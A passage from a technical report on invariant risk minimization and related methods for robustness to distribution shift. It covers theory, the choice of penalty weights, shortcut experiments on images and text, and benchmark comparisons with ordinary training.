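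In the example, the predictor 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂ has errors of 0.20 and 0.68 in the two training environments. Multiplying the second error by 2 and the first by −1, then adding them, gives 1.16. This equals the predictor's error at v = 1.75, which is noisier than either training environment. REx minimises the largest such weighted sum, given a limit on how negative the weights can be. With a limit of −1, it gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.36, the best choice for v = 1.75. A simpler version adds the variance of the errors across environments to the training objective.

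An invariant predictor can still have unequal errors. If the label is noisier in one hospital than in another, the causal predictor will have unequal errors and REx will penalise it, even though the relation between cause and label is the same in both. IRM doesn't penalise it, since a change in the label's noise doesn't change which classifier is best.

Anchor regression, from Bühlmann, Meinshausen and their co-workers, gives the modeller explicit control over how large a shift to guard against. It needs an anchor A, a recorded variable such as the environment label that affects the system from outside. Let r be the prediction error on one example, and let r_A be the part of r that a linear regression on A can explain. The method chooses the coefficients that minimise

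E[(r − r_A)²] + γ·E[r_A²].

At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the usual squared error, so the method reduces to ordinary regression. At γ = 0, it ignores any error that the anchor explains. As γ grows, it increasingly favours predictors whose errors are uncorrelated with the anchor.

Anchor regression with the environment label as anchor would do nothing in the example so far. The environments differ in the spread of X₂ but not in its average, so r_A is 0 for every linear predictor. Suppose instead that X₂ := Y + n + A, where n has variance 0.25 and A is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. The best predictor then gives X₂ a weight of b = 1/(1.25 + γ) and X₁ the rest, and the quantity being minimised is

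(1 − b)² + 0.25b² + γb².

This is also the mean squared error in a new environment that shifts X₂ by √γ. Choosing γ therefore means choosing the largest shift to protect against, as a multiple of the shift in the training data.

| γ | Largest shift covered | Weight on X₂ | Error with no shift | Error at the largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
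| 4 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Limit | any | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this example the limit is the causal predictor, but in general this holds only if the anchor moves the features in enough different ways and does not act on the label directly. The method also protects only against shifts in the directions that the anchor produced in training. Within those bounds it is easy to use. It amounts to ordinary regression on rescaled data, so it avoids the second drawback, and γ, unlike λ, has a meaning that a subject expert can discuss. For example, a doctor may have a view on whether next year's readings could drift three times as far as last year's.

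### How many environments IRM needs

Two environments were enough in the example because there was only one shortcut. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model in which the label generates some features in the same way everywhere and others, the shortcuts, in a way that depends on the environment. The modeller sees a mixture of all of them and has unlimited data. They prove that if the mixture is linear, the best invariant predictor is the optimum of the exact IRM objective if and only if there are more environments than environment-dependent features, so a hundred shortcuts would require at least 101 environments.

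Several unstable features can add up to something that looks stable. Suppose that grass signals a cow with strength 2 in the first country and 1 in the second, and that a bright sky does so with strength 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Each signal varies, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both countries. If the noise is the same everywhere, the best weight on that sum is also the same, so the sum satisfies the IRM constraint. Using the sum also improves the predictions, so IRM favours a model that includes it. A third country where both signals have strength 1 would expose the problem, because the sum there would be 2. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, with few environments and strong shortcuts, a predictor that uses only unstable features can satisfy the constraint and still have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

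Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a sufficient condition that requires slightly more environments. With ten stable features and 90 unstable ones, their theorem requires about 100 environments, while Rosenfeld and colleagues' requires 91. Arjovsky and colleagues called their result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments, but those experiments had simple shortcuts. Hospital scans may differ between sites in scanner, patient position, image compression and much else, and few collections cover a hundred hospitals.

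More environments may not help if the features are a non-linear function of hidden variables. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training data and all the features everywhere else. The training error and the penalty depend almost entirely on what happens near the training data, so they are nearly the same for this predictor as for the invariant one. With 100 unstable features, one version of this predictor differs from the invariant one on fewer than four training inputs in a million. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input. If the correlation between the unstable features and the label reverses strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

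The proof shows that such predictors exist, but not that gradient descent would find one. It does mean that a near-perfect score on the penalised objective guarantees very little far from the training data, unless the training environments roughly cover the range of possible ones. In that case, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do just as well.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a simpler way for a network to get round the constraint, by identifying the environment. IRM requires the same feature value to imply the same label in every environment. If the network's feature is the environment itself, no value occurs in more than one environment, so the requirement is met trivially. In their set of coloured digits, 90% of the images in one training environment belong to the first class, against 10%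 in the other, and the colours largely reveal which environment an image comes from. A network that infers the environment and predicts its majority class is right 90% of the time, whereas the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time because of deliberate label noise. Guo and colleagues propose a second penalty that makes the features of each class overlap across environments.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

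Some failures come from replacing the constraint with a gradient. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found one in a problem with two binary inputs and a label of +1 or −1. X₁ agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. X₂ agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error for each method, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

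| How often X₂ agrees with the label | ERM | Exact IRM | IRMv1 as λ → ∞ | Always predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 75% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 10% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Exact IRM works as intended, but IRMv1 does worse than ordinary training in the test environment, and its reliance on X₂ increases with the penalty weight λ.

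IRMv1 imposes only one equation per environment, which tests whether rescaling all the predictions at once would reduce the loss. Full invariance requires the label to have the same average in every environment for each value that the predictor can output. The predictor chosen by IRMv1 fails this condition. It outputs 0.29 when X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1, and given that output, the label averages 0.38 in the first training environment, 0.50 in the second and 0.98 in the test environment. The penalty is still zero in every environment of this family, because the predictor's output is too low for these inputs and too high for others, and the errors cancel in the gradient.

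Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1, in the limit of large λ, still picks the same mistaken predictor however many environments are added, as long as X₂ agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each. When they trained neural networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test error. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately, a setup closer to the two-input problem.

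Even exact IRM can choose badly between two invariant predictors. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, the first predictor has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second, which has the higher loss wherever θ is positive.

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that an exact solution to IRM's two-level problem minimises the worst-case error over all environments that share a fixed relation between the label and some of the inputs, here called the stable inputs. This set of environments is much broader than Kamath and colleagues' family, and only features derived from the stable inputs can be invariant across it. The main conditions are that the training data cover every value of the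 stable inputs, that the representation has more dimensions than those inputs, and that any relation which is stable across the training environments is stable across all of them. The last condition is the hard one to meet, and Toyota and Fukumizu note that nobody has yet worked out what training environments would guarantee it in their general setting. Because the theorem assumes an exact solution, it does not guarantee the same result for IRMv1.

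### Optimising the objective and choosing λ

The IRMv1 objective can have several local minima even for linear models with squared error, so the result of training can depend on the starting point. Ordinary linear regression avoids this because its error surface is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Reducing the IRMv1 penalty also conflicts with reducing the training error. In the X₁, X₂ example, any step from the ERM solution that reduces the penalty increases the training error.

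*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) treats IRM-style training as a problem with several objectives and attributes its failures to two causes. Both concern the Pareto front, the set of solutions that can't be improved on one objective without worsening another. The first is that a practical penalty like IRMv1's can remove the invariant solution from the front. This happens in Kamath and colleagues' two-input problem, where another predictor also has zero penalty but a lower training error than the invariant one, so no choice of the penalty weight λ helps.

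The second is that minimising a sum of the objectives with a fixed weight can't reach every point on the front. Suppose training could end at one of three models, with errors of 0, 0.6 and 1 and penalties of 1, 0.6 and 0. None of them is worse than another on both counts. If the total is the error plus λ times the penalty, the middle model beats the first only if λ is above 1.5 and the last only if λ is below about 0.67. No λ meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects the middle model, even if it is the most desirable. Multi-objective methods keep the error and the penalty separate and can aim for such a point, but someone still has to choose a rule for which point to aim for.

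Choosing λ would be a problem even with a perfect optimiser. The usual method is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest error on fresh data from the training environments. In the X₁, X₂ example this always selects λ = 0, because ERM by construction has the lowest error on those environments. Holding out a whole environment is better, but the λ selected then depends on which environment is held out. Of the values in the earlier table, λ = 10 is best for a held-out environment with v = 1.5 and λ = 100 is best for one with v = 4, while at v = 100 the causal limit has lower error than any of them. The right λ depends on the size of the future shift, which is unknown.

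Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 on their coloured digits using accuracy in both the training and test environments, but set those for ERM arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues ran the same problem, IRMv1 generally had a much lower test error than ERM. But the network that scored best on the training objective did notably worse in the test environment than a model that always predicts 0. As of 2021, they knew of no principled way to choose λ, the weight on IRMv1's invariance penalty.

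A very large λ is also unsafe when data are limited. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which IRM can learn the invariant predictor, then changed the underlying probabilities by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. After the change, only the predictor that always outputs 0 satisfied the constraint exactly. A modeller therefore needs a λ large enough to suppress the shortcut but small enough to tolerate sampling error, and the upper limit depends on the amount of data.

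### Repairs proposed in 2025

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) try to remove the need to choose λ. They build on earlier work by Lai and Wang, who interpreted the IRMv1 penalty as a form of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes overall. In image restoration, which uses total variation to remove noise, penalising absolute gradients preserves sharp edges better than penalising squared ones. The corresponding change to IRM averages the absolute gradients over environments and then squares the result. For 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂, whose gradients are 0 and 0.96, this halves the penalty from 0.46 to 0.23, while the causal predictor's penalty remains zero.

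A new version from 2025 makes λ the output of a second set of parameters, which are trained to increase the penalty while the main model is trained to reduce the whole objective. Wang and colleagues report that this outperforms a fixed λ in most of their experiments. The modeller still influences λ through the limit on the second set of parameters and the size of the training steps. The penalty is never negative, so those parameters can always increase it by raising λ, and only these two settings stop λ from growing. The convergence proof uses steps that shrink so fast that their total length is finite. Any procedure with such steps will settle somewhere, but the proof does not show that it settles on an invariant predictor.

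Yoshida and Slavakis address a different weakness, which especially affects large networks. They prove that if a model's training error is small, its IRMv1 penalty must also be small, whatever features it uses. A network with enough parameters to fit its training data almost perfectly through shortcuts will therefore have almost no penalty.

Their repair squares each example's gradient before averaging, so positive and negative gradients can no longer cancel. Like the error, the new penalty is linear in the data distribution, so they can extrapolate it as REx does, either by taking the worst combination of environments with some negative weights or by adding the variance across environments. They report better accuracy than earlier IRM variants on synthetic data and four image datasets.

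In the X₁, X₂ example with normally distributed variables, the per-example penalty for 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂ is 1.4 when v = 0.25 and 8.0 when v = 1, so extrapolating to noisier environments greatly increases its penalty. The causal predictor has a penalty of 4 in both environments, because Y contains noise that no predictor can remove. Always predicting 0 has no penalty, so a very large λ would push the model towards doing that, even with unlimited data. The value of λ therefore still needs careful tuning.

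## Controlled experiments in which the shortcut is made to fail

When a researcher plants a shortcut in the training data and reverses it in the test data, the model's accuracy shows how heavily it relied on the shortcut. IRM has its best results in experiments of this kind, which also measure how much accuracy a model loses by being invariant.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM in 2019 on a coloured-digit problem called Colored MNIST. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and changes it in three steps:

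1. Label each image 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour each image red or green, so that the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

Because of the flipped labels, the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicts it 85% of the time on average in training, so ERM favours colour.

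| Model | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRM's accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ERM's in the training environments and 49.8 points higher in the test environment, where it was still 8 points below the best invariant model. The test figure probably overstates IRM's performance somewhat, given Kamath and colleagues' point about how the settings were chosen. The problem also suits IRM unusually well because some labels are flipped. Without the flips, shape would predict the label perfectly and ERM would gain much less from using colour.

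### Three ways to create a shortcut in text

In Colored MNIST the label determines the colour, but shortcuts can arise in other ways. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, by Grunenwald and colleagues, compared three of them. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, then trained a linear classifier on those numbers without changing DistilBERT's parameters. ERM and IRM therefore adjusted the same weights on the same features and differed only in the IRMv1 penalty.

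The three tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, to assign an AG News article to one of four topics, and to tell thrillers from romances by their IMDB plot descriptions. Grunenwald and colleagues regard the first two tasks as causal, because the text influences the label, and the IMDB task as anti-causal, because a film's genre influences its description. They kept the classes equally common in every environment. If the proportions had changed, the best prediction of a cause from its effect would have changed too, as in the example of the two clinics.

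In the diagrams below, Y is the label and Z is a hidden property that produces the shortcut.

In the **label-generated** design (Y → Z → inserted word), the label determines which word the researchers insert throughout the text. In the book reviews, they inserted "moon" or "sun" before common words such as "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test environment. The researchers also gave 20% of the training texts a wrong label before inserting the words.

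In the **confounding** experiment (Y ← U → Z → inserted word), a hidden variable U influences both the label Y and, through Z, the inserted word. The researchers used U to overwrite some of the labels, then inserted a word that indicated the wrong value of U 1% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other. In the test environment the word always indicated the wrong value, and the researchers scored the models on the original labels. The effect of U on the label stayed the same throughout. If it had varied, IRM would have had no stable relation to find.

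**Selection bias (Y → S ← Z → feature of the text).** S records whether a text is in the dataset, which depends on both its label (Y) and some other property (Z). The label and the property can then be correlated in the dataset even if they are unrelated elsewhere. The researchers created this bias by choosing which texts to include, without inserting anything into them. For the plot descriptions, 70% of one training environment and 90% of the other consisted of long romances and short thrillers. The test environment had only short romances and long thrillers. Length was also the shortcut in the news articles, and the star rating was the shortcut in the book reviews.

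| Mechanism | Dataset | ERM, in distribution | IRM, in distribution | ERM, shortcut reversed | IRM, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Label-generated | AG News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label-generated | IMDB | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | Amazon | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Confounding | AG News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
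| Confounding | IMDB | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection bias | Amazon | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Selection bias | AG News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection bias | IMDB | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points of accuracy in distribution and gained between 6.9 and 58.1 when the shortcut reversed. Whether it has the higher overall accuracy depends on what share of future texts come from the reversed environment, assuming the rest resemble the training data. That share must exceed about 4% for label-generated shortcuts in the plot descriptions and 36% for selection bias in the news articles. The thresholds for the other seven cases fall in between.

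These results are good evidence that the penalty can suppress a shortcut when the training environments reveal it and the rest of the text remains predictive, but the researchers created both conditions. They also made the shortcut reverse completely, which is the most favourable test for IRM, and few real shortcuts are likely to become wrong every time.

Grunenwald and colleagues chose a penalty weight of λ = 100 by comparing accuracies under reversal, which is impossible for a truly unseen environment. This matters little for label-generated shortcuts and selection bias, because at the 20% noise level IRM beat ERM on every dataset with all four values of λ they tried. The confounding results are less secure, because ERM had the higher accuracy in all 48 comparisons under confounding in the search for λ. This conflicts with the table above and with the researchers' statement that IRM consistently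 did better.

### How much the environments must differ

If two training environments have the same distribution, the classifier with the lowest pooled error also has the lowest error in each of them. The ERM solution then has no penalty, so it also minimises the IRM objective.

A short calculation suggests how large a difference between environments IRM needs. Suppose the inserted word matches the label with probability 0.85 + Δ/2 in one environment and 0.85 − Δ/2 in the other, and the rest of the text reveals the label except for the 20% of labels that are wrong. One model uses only the word and assigns a probability of 85% to the class it indicates. Another uses only the rest of the text and assigns 80%. Summed over the two environments, the word model's logarithmic loss is 0.155 lower than the text model's, whatever the value of Δ. The word model has a penalty of about 1.5Δ², and the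 text model has none. At λ = 100, the text model has the lower objective once Δ exceeds about 0.03, or three percentage points.

The experimental results support this. Grunenwald and colleagues varied the difference between the environments and found that a small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut. Accuracy under reversal tended to rise as the difference grew. However, each training environment had at least 35,000 texts. With 200 records from each of two hospitals, chance alone would often produce a difference of three points.

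The amount of label noise also matters. The table gives accuracy when a shortcut generated from the label is reversed, averaged over different shortcut strengths. IRM uses λ = 100.

| Dataset | ERM, no wrong labels | IRM, no wrong labels | ERM, 25% wrong | IRM, 25% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 41.2% | 67.6% | 6.1% | 67.2% |
| AG News | 80.7% | 73.3% | 30.9% | 80.5% |
| IMDB | 51.6% | 68.5% | 7.5% | 73.8% |

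With clean labels, ERM was more accurate than IRM on the news articles, even though every inserted word pointed to the wrong topic. Presumably the articles' own words identify the topic so well that ERM relied little on the inserted ones. Much of IRM's advantage in the main results therefore comes from corrupting a fifth of the labels. Real labels are often noisy too, but a realistic test would have to match the amount of noise in the application.

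### Gender and profession

Two further tests use more realistic shortcuts. Bias in Bios is a collection of about 400,000 short biographies, each labelled with a profession and a gender. Here the association between the two comes from the original data. The classifier doesn't receive gender as an input but can infer it from names and pronouns.

Grunenwald and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one using people's biographies. They resampled the biographies so that 99% of people in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test environment had the gender typical of their profession. They also flipped 25% of the training labels, because the vocabulary of a profession would otherwise have made it too easy to identify.

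Over ten pairs of professions, mean accuracy in the test environment rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM, and IRM did better on every pair. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, because a model relies more on gender when little else separates two professions. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five most similar pairs, and from 58.4% to 85.3% for five very different pairs.

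IRM performed less well on two pairs of professions than the averages suggest. For attorneys and paralegals, it raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. For DJs and paralegals, the gain averaged 6.6 points over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 13.2 points. Ordinary training (ERM) doesn't always collapse when gender becomes misleading. In a single run with six professions to choose from, ERM alone reached 70.6% accuracy with the association reversed, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

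### Actor names and the cost of ignoring them

The other test was to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. In 5% of the training reviews, the researchers replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman's or Adam Sandler's. In the first training environment, Freeman's name always went with positive reviews and Sandler's with negative ones. In the second, this held 85% of the time. DistilBERT may already have learned associations with these names during pretraining, unlike with "moon" and "sun".

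The researchers tested each review in three versions: unaltered, with the name that matched its sentiment, and with the name that didn't.

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three pooled | 73.9% | 70.4% |

ERM is 3.5 points ahead on the pooled score but 9.7 points behind when the name is misleading. Its accuracy varies by almost 30 points depending on which name appears, against 5.5 points for IRM. Most of this variation is missing from the pooled score because ERM's gains from helpful names offset its losses from misleading ones. Averages over environments have the same weakness. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) proposes another causal training method, which matched its competitors on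 average accuracy but beat them in the worst environment.

The pooled score is still the right measure for someone who expects helpful and misleading names equally often, and ERM would be their better choice despite its reliance on the names. If names never helped, and reviews were either unaltered or misleading, IRM would score higher once more than 31% were misleading.

A smaller penalty gives a milder trade-off. The next table shows the pooled accuracy for each λ and how many points a misleading name takes off the accuracy on unaltered reviews.

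| λ | Pooled accuracy | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| 25 | 74.0% | 16.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

At λ = 10, IRM relied less on the names without losing pooled accuracy. Its 0.6-point lead over ERM is about the size of the variation between training runs, so their accuracy is better treated as equal. Larger penalties reduced the average loss further but lowered accuracy.

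The average loss in accuracy is misleading at λ = 100, for a similar reason to the pooled score. Putting Sandler's name in a positive review now raises accuracy by 5.1 points, so the classifier has begun to treat his name as evidence of a good review. This gain partly cancels the 14.8-point drop when Freeman's name is put in negative reviews. A single penalty can therefore overcorrect one half of a shortcut while leaving much of the other half in place. If we ignore whether the changes are gains or losses, the classifier depends least on the names at λ = 75.

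The best λ also changed with how common the names were. Pooled accuracy was highest at λ = 10 when names appeared in 10% of the training reviews, and at λ = 25 and λ = 50 when they appeared in 25%. For the biographies, the researchers used λ = 1,000, so a value that suits one task may be wrong by a factor of 100 for another.

### Training the whole language model

A linear classifier on frozen features can't memorise tens of thousands of texts with many wrong labels, so it avoids the vanishing penalty that Yoshida and Slavakis identified as a weakness of IRMv1 in large networks. The frozen-feature experiments give little indication of what IRM would do under full fine-tuning, the common practice of adjusting all of a language model's parameters for a new task.

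An earlier paper by Dranker, He and Belinkov, *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (2021), gives a less encouraging answer. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), moving in stages from an artificial problem to a more natural one.

In the artificial problem, the premise and the hypothesis were single letters, and the right answer depended on whether they matched. An extra letter correctly indicated the training label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the next experiment, BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives, was fine-tuned on SNLI, a large collection of real sentence pairs. A marker added to the pairs matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

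The last experiments used shortcuts already present in the data. In SNLI, words such as "not" in the hypothesis often go with the label "contradiction". In MNLI, a similar collection, a hypothesis that shares many words with the premise is more likely to follow from it. Dranker and colleagues trained a separate model using only the shortcut as input and sorted the sentence pairs by whether its prediction was correct. They then sampled the pairs to build two environments, one where the shortcut was right 70% of the time and one where it was right 90% of the time.

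| Experiment | ERM, shortcut helpful | IRM, shortcut helpful | ERM, shortcut misleading | IRM, shortcut misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 85.3 | 75.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| SNLI with added markers | 93.5 | 92.3 | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| SNLI, clues in the hypothesis | 97.4 | 91.4 | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| MNLI, shared words | 96.7 | 95.4 | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The figures are percentages correct, except in the MNLI row, which uses the F1 score, a measure suited to classes of unequal size.

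IRM's gain fell from 100 points to 4.3, then to 2.5 and 1.5 with the natural shortcuts. The last two gains are small compared with the variation between runs. In the SNLI experiment with natural shortcuts, IRM lost 6 points where the shortcut was helpful, so on a mixed test set it would beat ERM only if the shortcut were misleading in more than about 71% of cases.

Both methods behaved less extremely with the added markers than with single letters. ERM didn't rely only on the markers, because BERT could get about 90% of the answers right from the sentences alone, while the markers were right only 80% of the time on average. IRM didn't ignore the markers completely. It recovered less than half of the accuracy that ERM lost on the misleading cases, compared with the 88.9% scored by a model trained without markers.

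The contrast with Grunenwald and colleagues' results can't all be attributed to full fine-tuning. Dranker and colleagues also didn't corrupt the labels in their SNLI and MNLI experiments or use out-of-distribution data to choose their settings. The natural cases where the shortcut was misleading were also inherently harder. In SNLI, all five human annotators agreed on 38% of them, compared with 60% of the cases where the shortcut was helpful.

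Both studies tested only environments that the researchers had helped create. The 2021 work produced all of its environments by sampling according to the strength of a known shortcut, although Grunenwald and colleagues describe them as natural genres of text. Anyone using this procedure must identify the shortcut beforehand, and could then also use a method that targets a known bias directly.

Dranker and colleagues also found that IRM needed a shortcut that was strong and present in many of the examples, as well as a large training set. When any of these was lacking, IRM became less stable and ERM tended to do better. With the natural shortcuts and smaller training sets, some IRM runs had close to chance accuracy even on the training data.

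The benefit didn't extend to other tests of similar shortcuts. On SNLI pairs with rewritten premises, the two methods were about equal, at 58.6% for ERM and 59.2% for IRM. HANS tests for reliance on word overlap, the same kind of shortcut as in the MNLI experiment. On its examples where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, ERM was right at most 6% of the time in each of the three categories, and IRM at most 2%.

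## Benchmark comparisons of causal training methods with ordinary training

In the coloured-digit and edited-text experiments, the researchers knew what the shortcut was because they had planted or selected it. Large benchmarks collect data from sources that already differ, and nobody controls whether a shortcut that works in one source fails in another. On these benchmarks, IRM and similar methods have shown no consistent advantage over ordinary training (ERM). Researchers disagree about whether this reflects a weakness in the methods or in the benchmarks.

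### DomainBed

Two of the four inventors of IRM ran the best-known comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets. For each dataset they hid one environment, trained on the others and measured accuracy in the hidden one, then repeated this for every environment and averaged the results. They compared nine training methods:

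- ERM
- IRM
- Group DRO, which gives more weight to environments with larger errors
- Mixup, which trains on blends of examples from different environments
- MLDG, which trains a model so that what it learns from some environments also helps in others
- DANN, C-DANN, CORAL and MMD, which all make the network's features similarly distributed across environments

They tried 20 randomly chosen settings per method and hidden environment and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives accuracy when they chose the settings using fresh data from the training environments.

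| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How often colour agrees with the label | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| VLCS | Which collection the photograph came from | 77.4% | 78.1% |
| PACS | Photograph, painting, cartoon or sketch | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 67.5% | 66.6% |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the camera trap | 47.2% | 47.9% |
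| DomainNet | Style of picture | 41.2% | 35.7% |
| **Average** | | **67.0%** | **66.0%** |

IRM's average is one point below ERM's, and most of that gap comes from DomainNet. On the other six datasets, the two methods are within 1.3 points of each other, and IRM is ahead on two. None of the other seven methods beat ERM's average by more than a point.

ERM also beat the published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected for four of the datasets. They suspected that their larger network, random alterations to the training images and careful tuning explained this, and said other methods might benefit from the same improvements. ERM's lead shrank as new methods appeared. In the conference version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), a competitor beat ERM on PACS by 87.8% to 85.5%, and ERM's average lead over the best rival on each dataset was only 0.3 points.

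ERM's 52% on Colored MNIST is an average over three hidden environments, which is why it is so much higher than the 17% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported. If the environment with reversed colours is hidden, a model that relies on colour will be right about 10% of the time. If either of the others is hidden, the training data include the reversed environment, so colour agrees with the label only about half the time in the pooled data. ERM then has to use the digit's shape, which can give up to 75% accuracy. The average of 10, 75 and 75 is 53. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* reports that adding another environment with reversed colours brought the worst accuracy of the standard methods much closer to their median, whereas adding one with colours in the usual direction did not. If the training data include cases where a shortcut such as colour fails, ordinary training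 can discard it without an added penalty term.

### How the choice of settings decides the result

Every method has settings to choose, such as IRM's penalty weight λ. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three rules for choosing them. The first takes the settings with the highest accuracy on fresh data from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and takes the settings that do best on average across the left-out environments. The third, which they call an oracle, uses data from the test environment. They don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark, since nobody has such data when the environment is new.

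| Settings chosen on | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| A left-out training environment | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test environment (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On the coloured digits, the choice of rule affects IRM's results far more than the difference between IRM and ERM does. As in the X₁, X₂ example, the first rule tends to pick a setting at which IRM isn't suppressing the shortcut. The second rule has a different defect here. With one of the three environments hidden and another left out, IRM has only one to train on and nothing to compare it with, so λ is chosen without testing IRM on the problem it is supposed to solve.

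With the oracle, which gives unrealistic help in choosing λ, IRM has a slightly higher overall average than ERM. This lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where the researchers built the shortcut into the data. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. I think this conclusion has held up better than anything else in their paper, though six years later how to choose those settings is still an unsolved problem.

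In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the accuracy used to choose settings for shortcut-correction methods greatly overestimated their accuracy on test data. With more complex shortcuts, it sometimes led to the wrong settings. In all but one dataset, each minority group had only two examples. A model that guesses between two classes has a one in four chance of getting both right, so among 20 such models, at least one will almost certainly get both right.

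### WILDS, TableShift and later comparisons

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects distribution shifts from practical applications. Its tasks include detecting tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals and detecting toxic comments about different demographic groups. *TableShift* (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) does the same for tabular data. It found that methods designed for robustness could narrow the shift gap, but they also reduced in-distribution accuracy. A model can narrow the gap simply by becoming less accurate in distribution, so a narrower gap is not in itself a benefit.

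The overall finding has changed little since. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) found no clear evidence that the specialised methods beat ERM across standard benchmarks. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the research on DomainBed and WILDS in the same way.

One reason may be that "invariance" means different things in different methods. Wang and Veitch (2022) point out in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* that the methods generally contradict each other. The two clinics from the start of the report, which differ only in how common the disease is, illustrate this.

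| What must match between the clinics | First clinic | Second clinic | Keep the symptom? |
|---|---|---|---|
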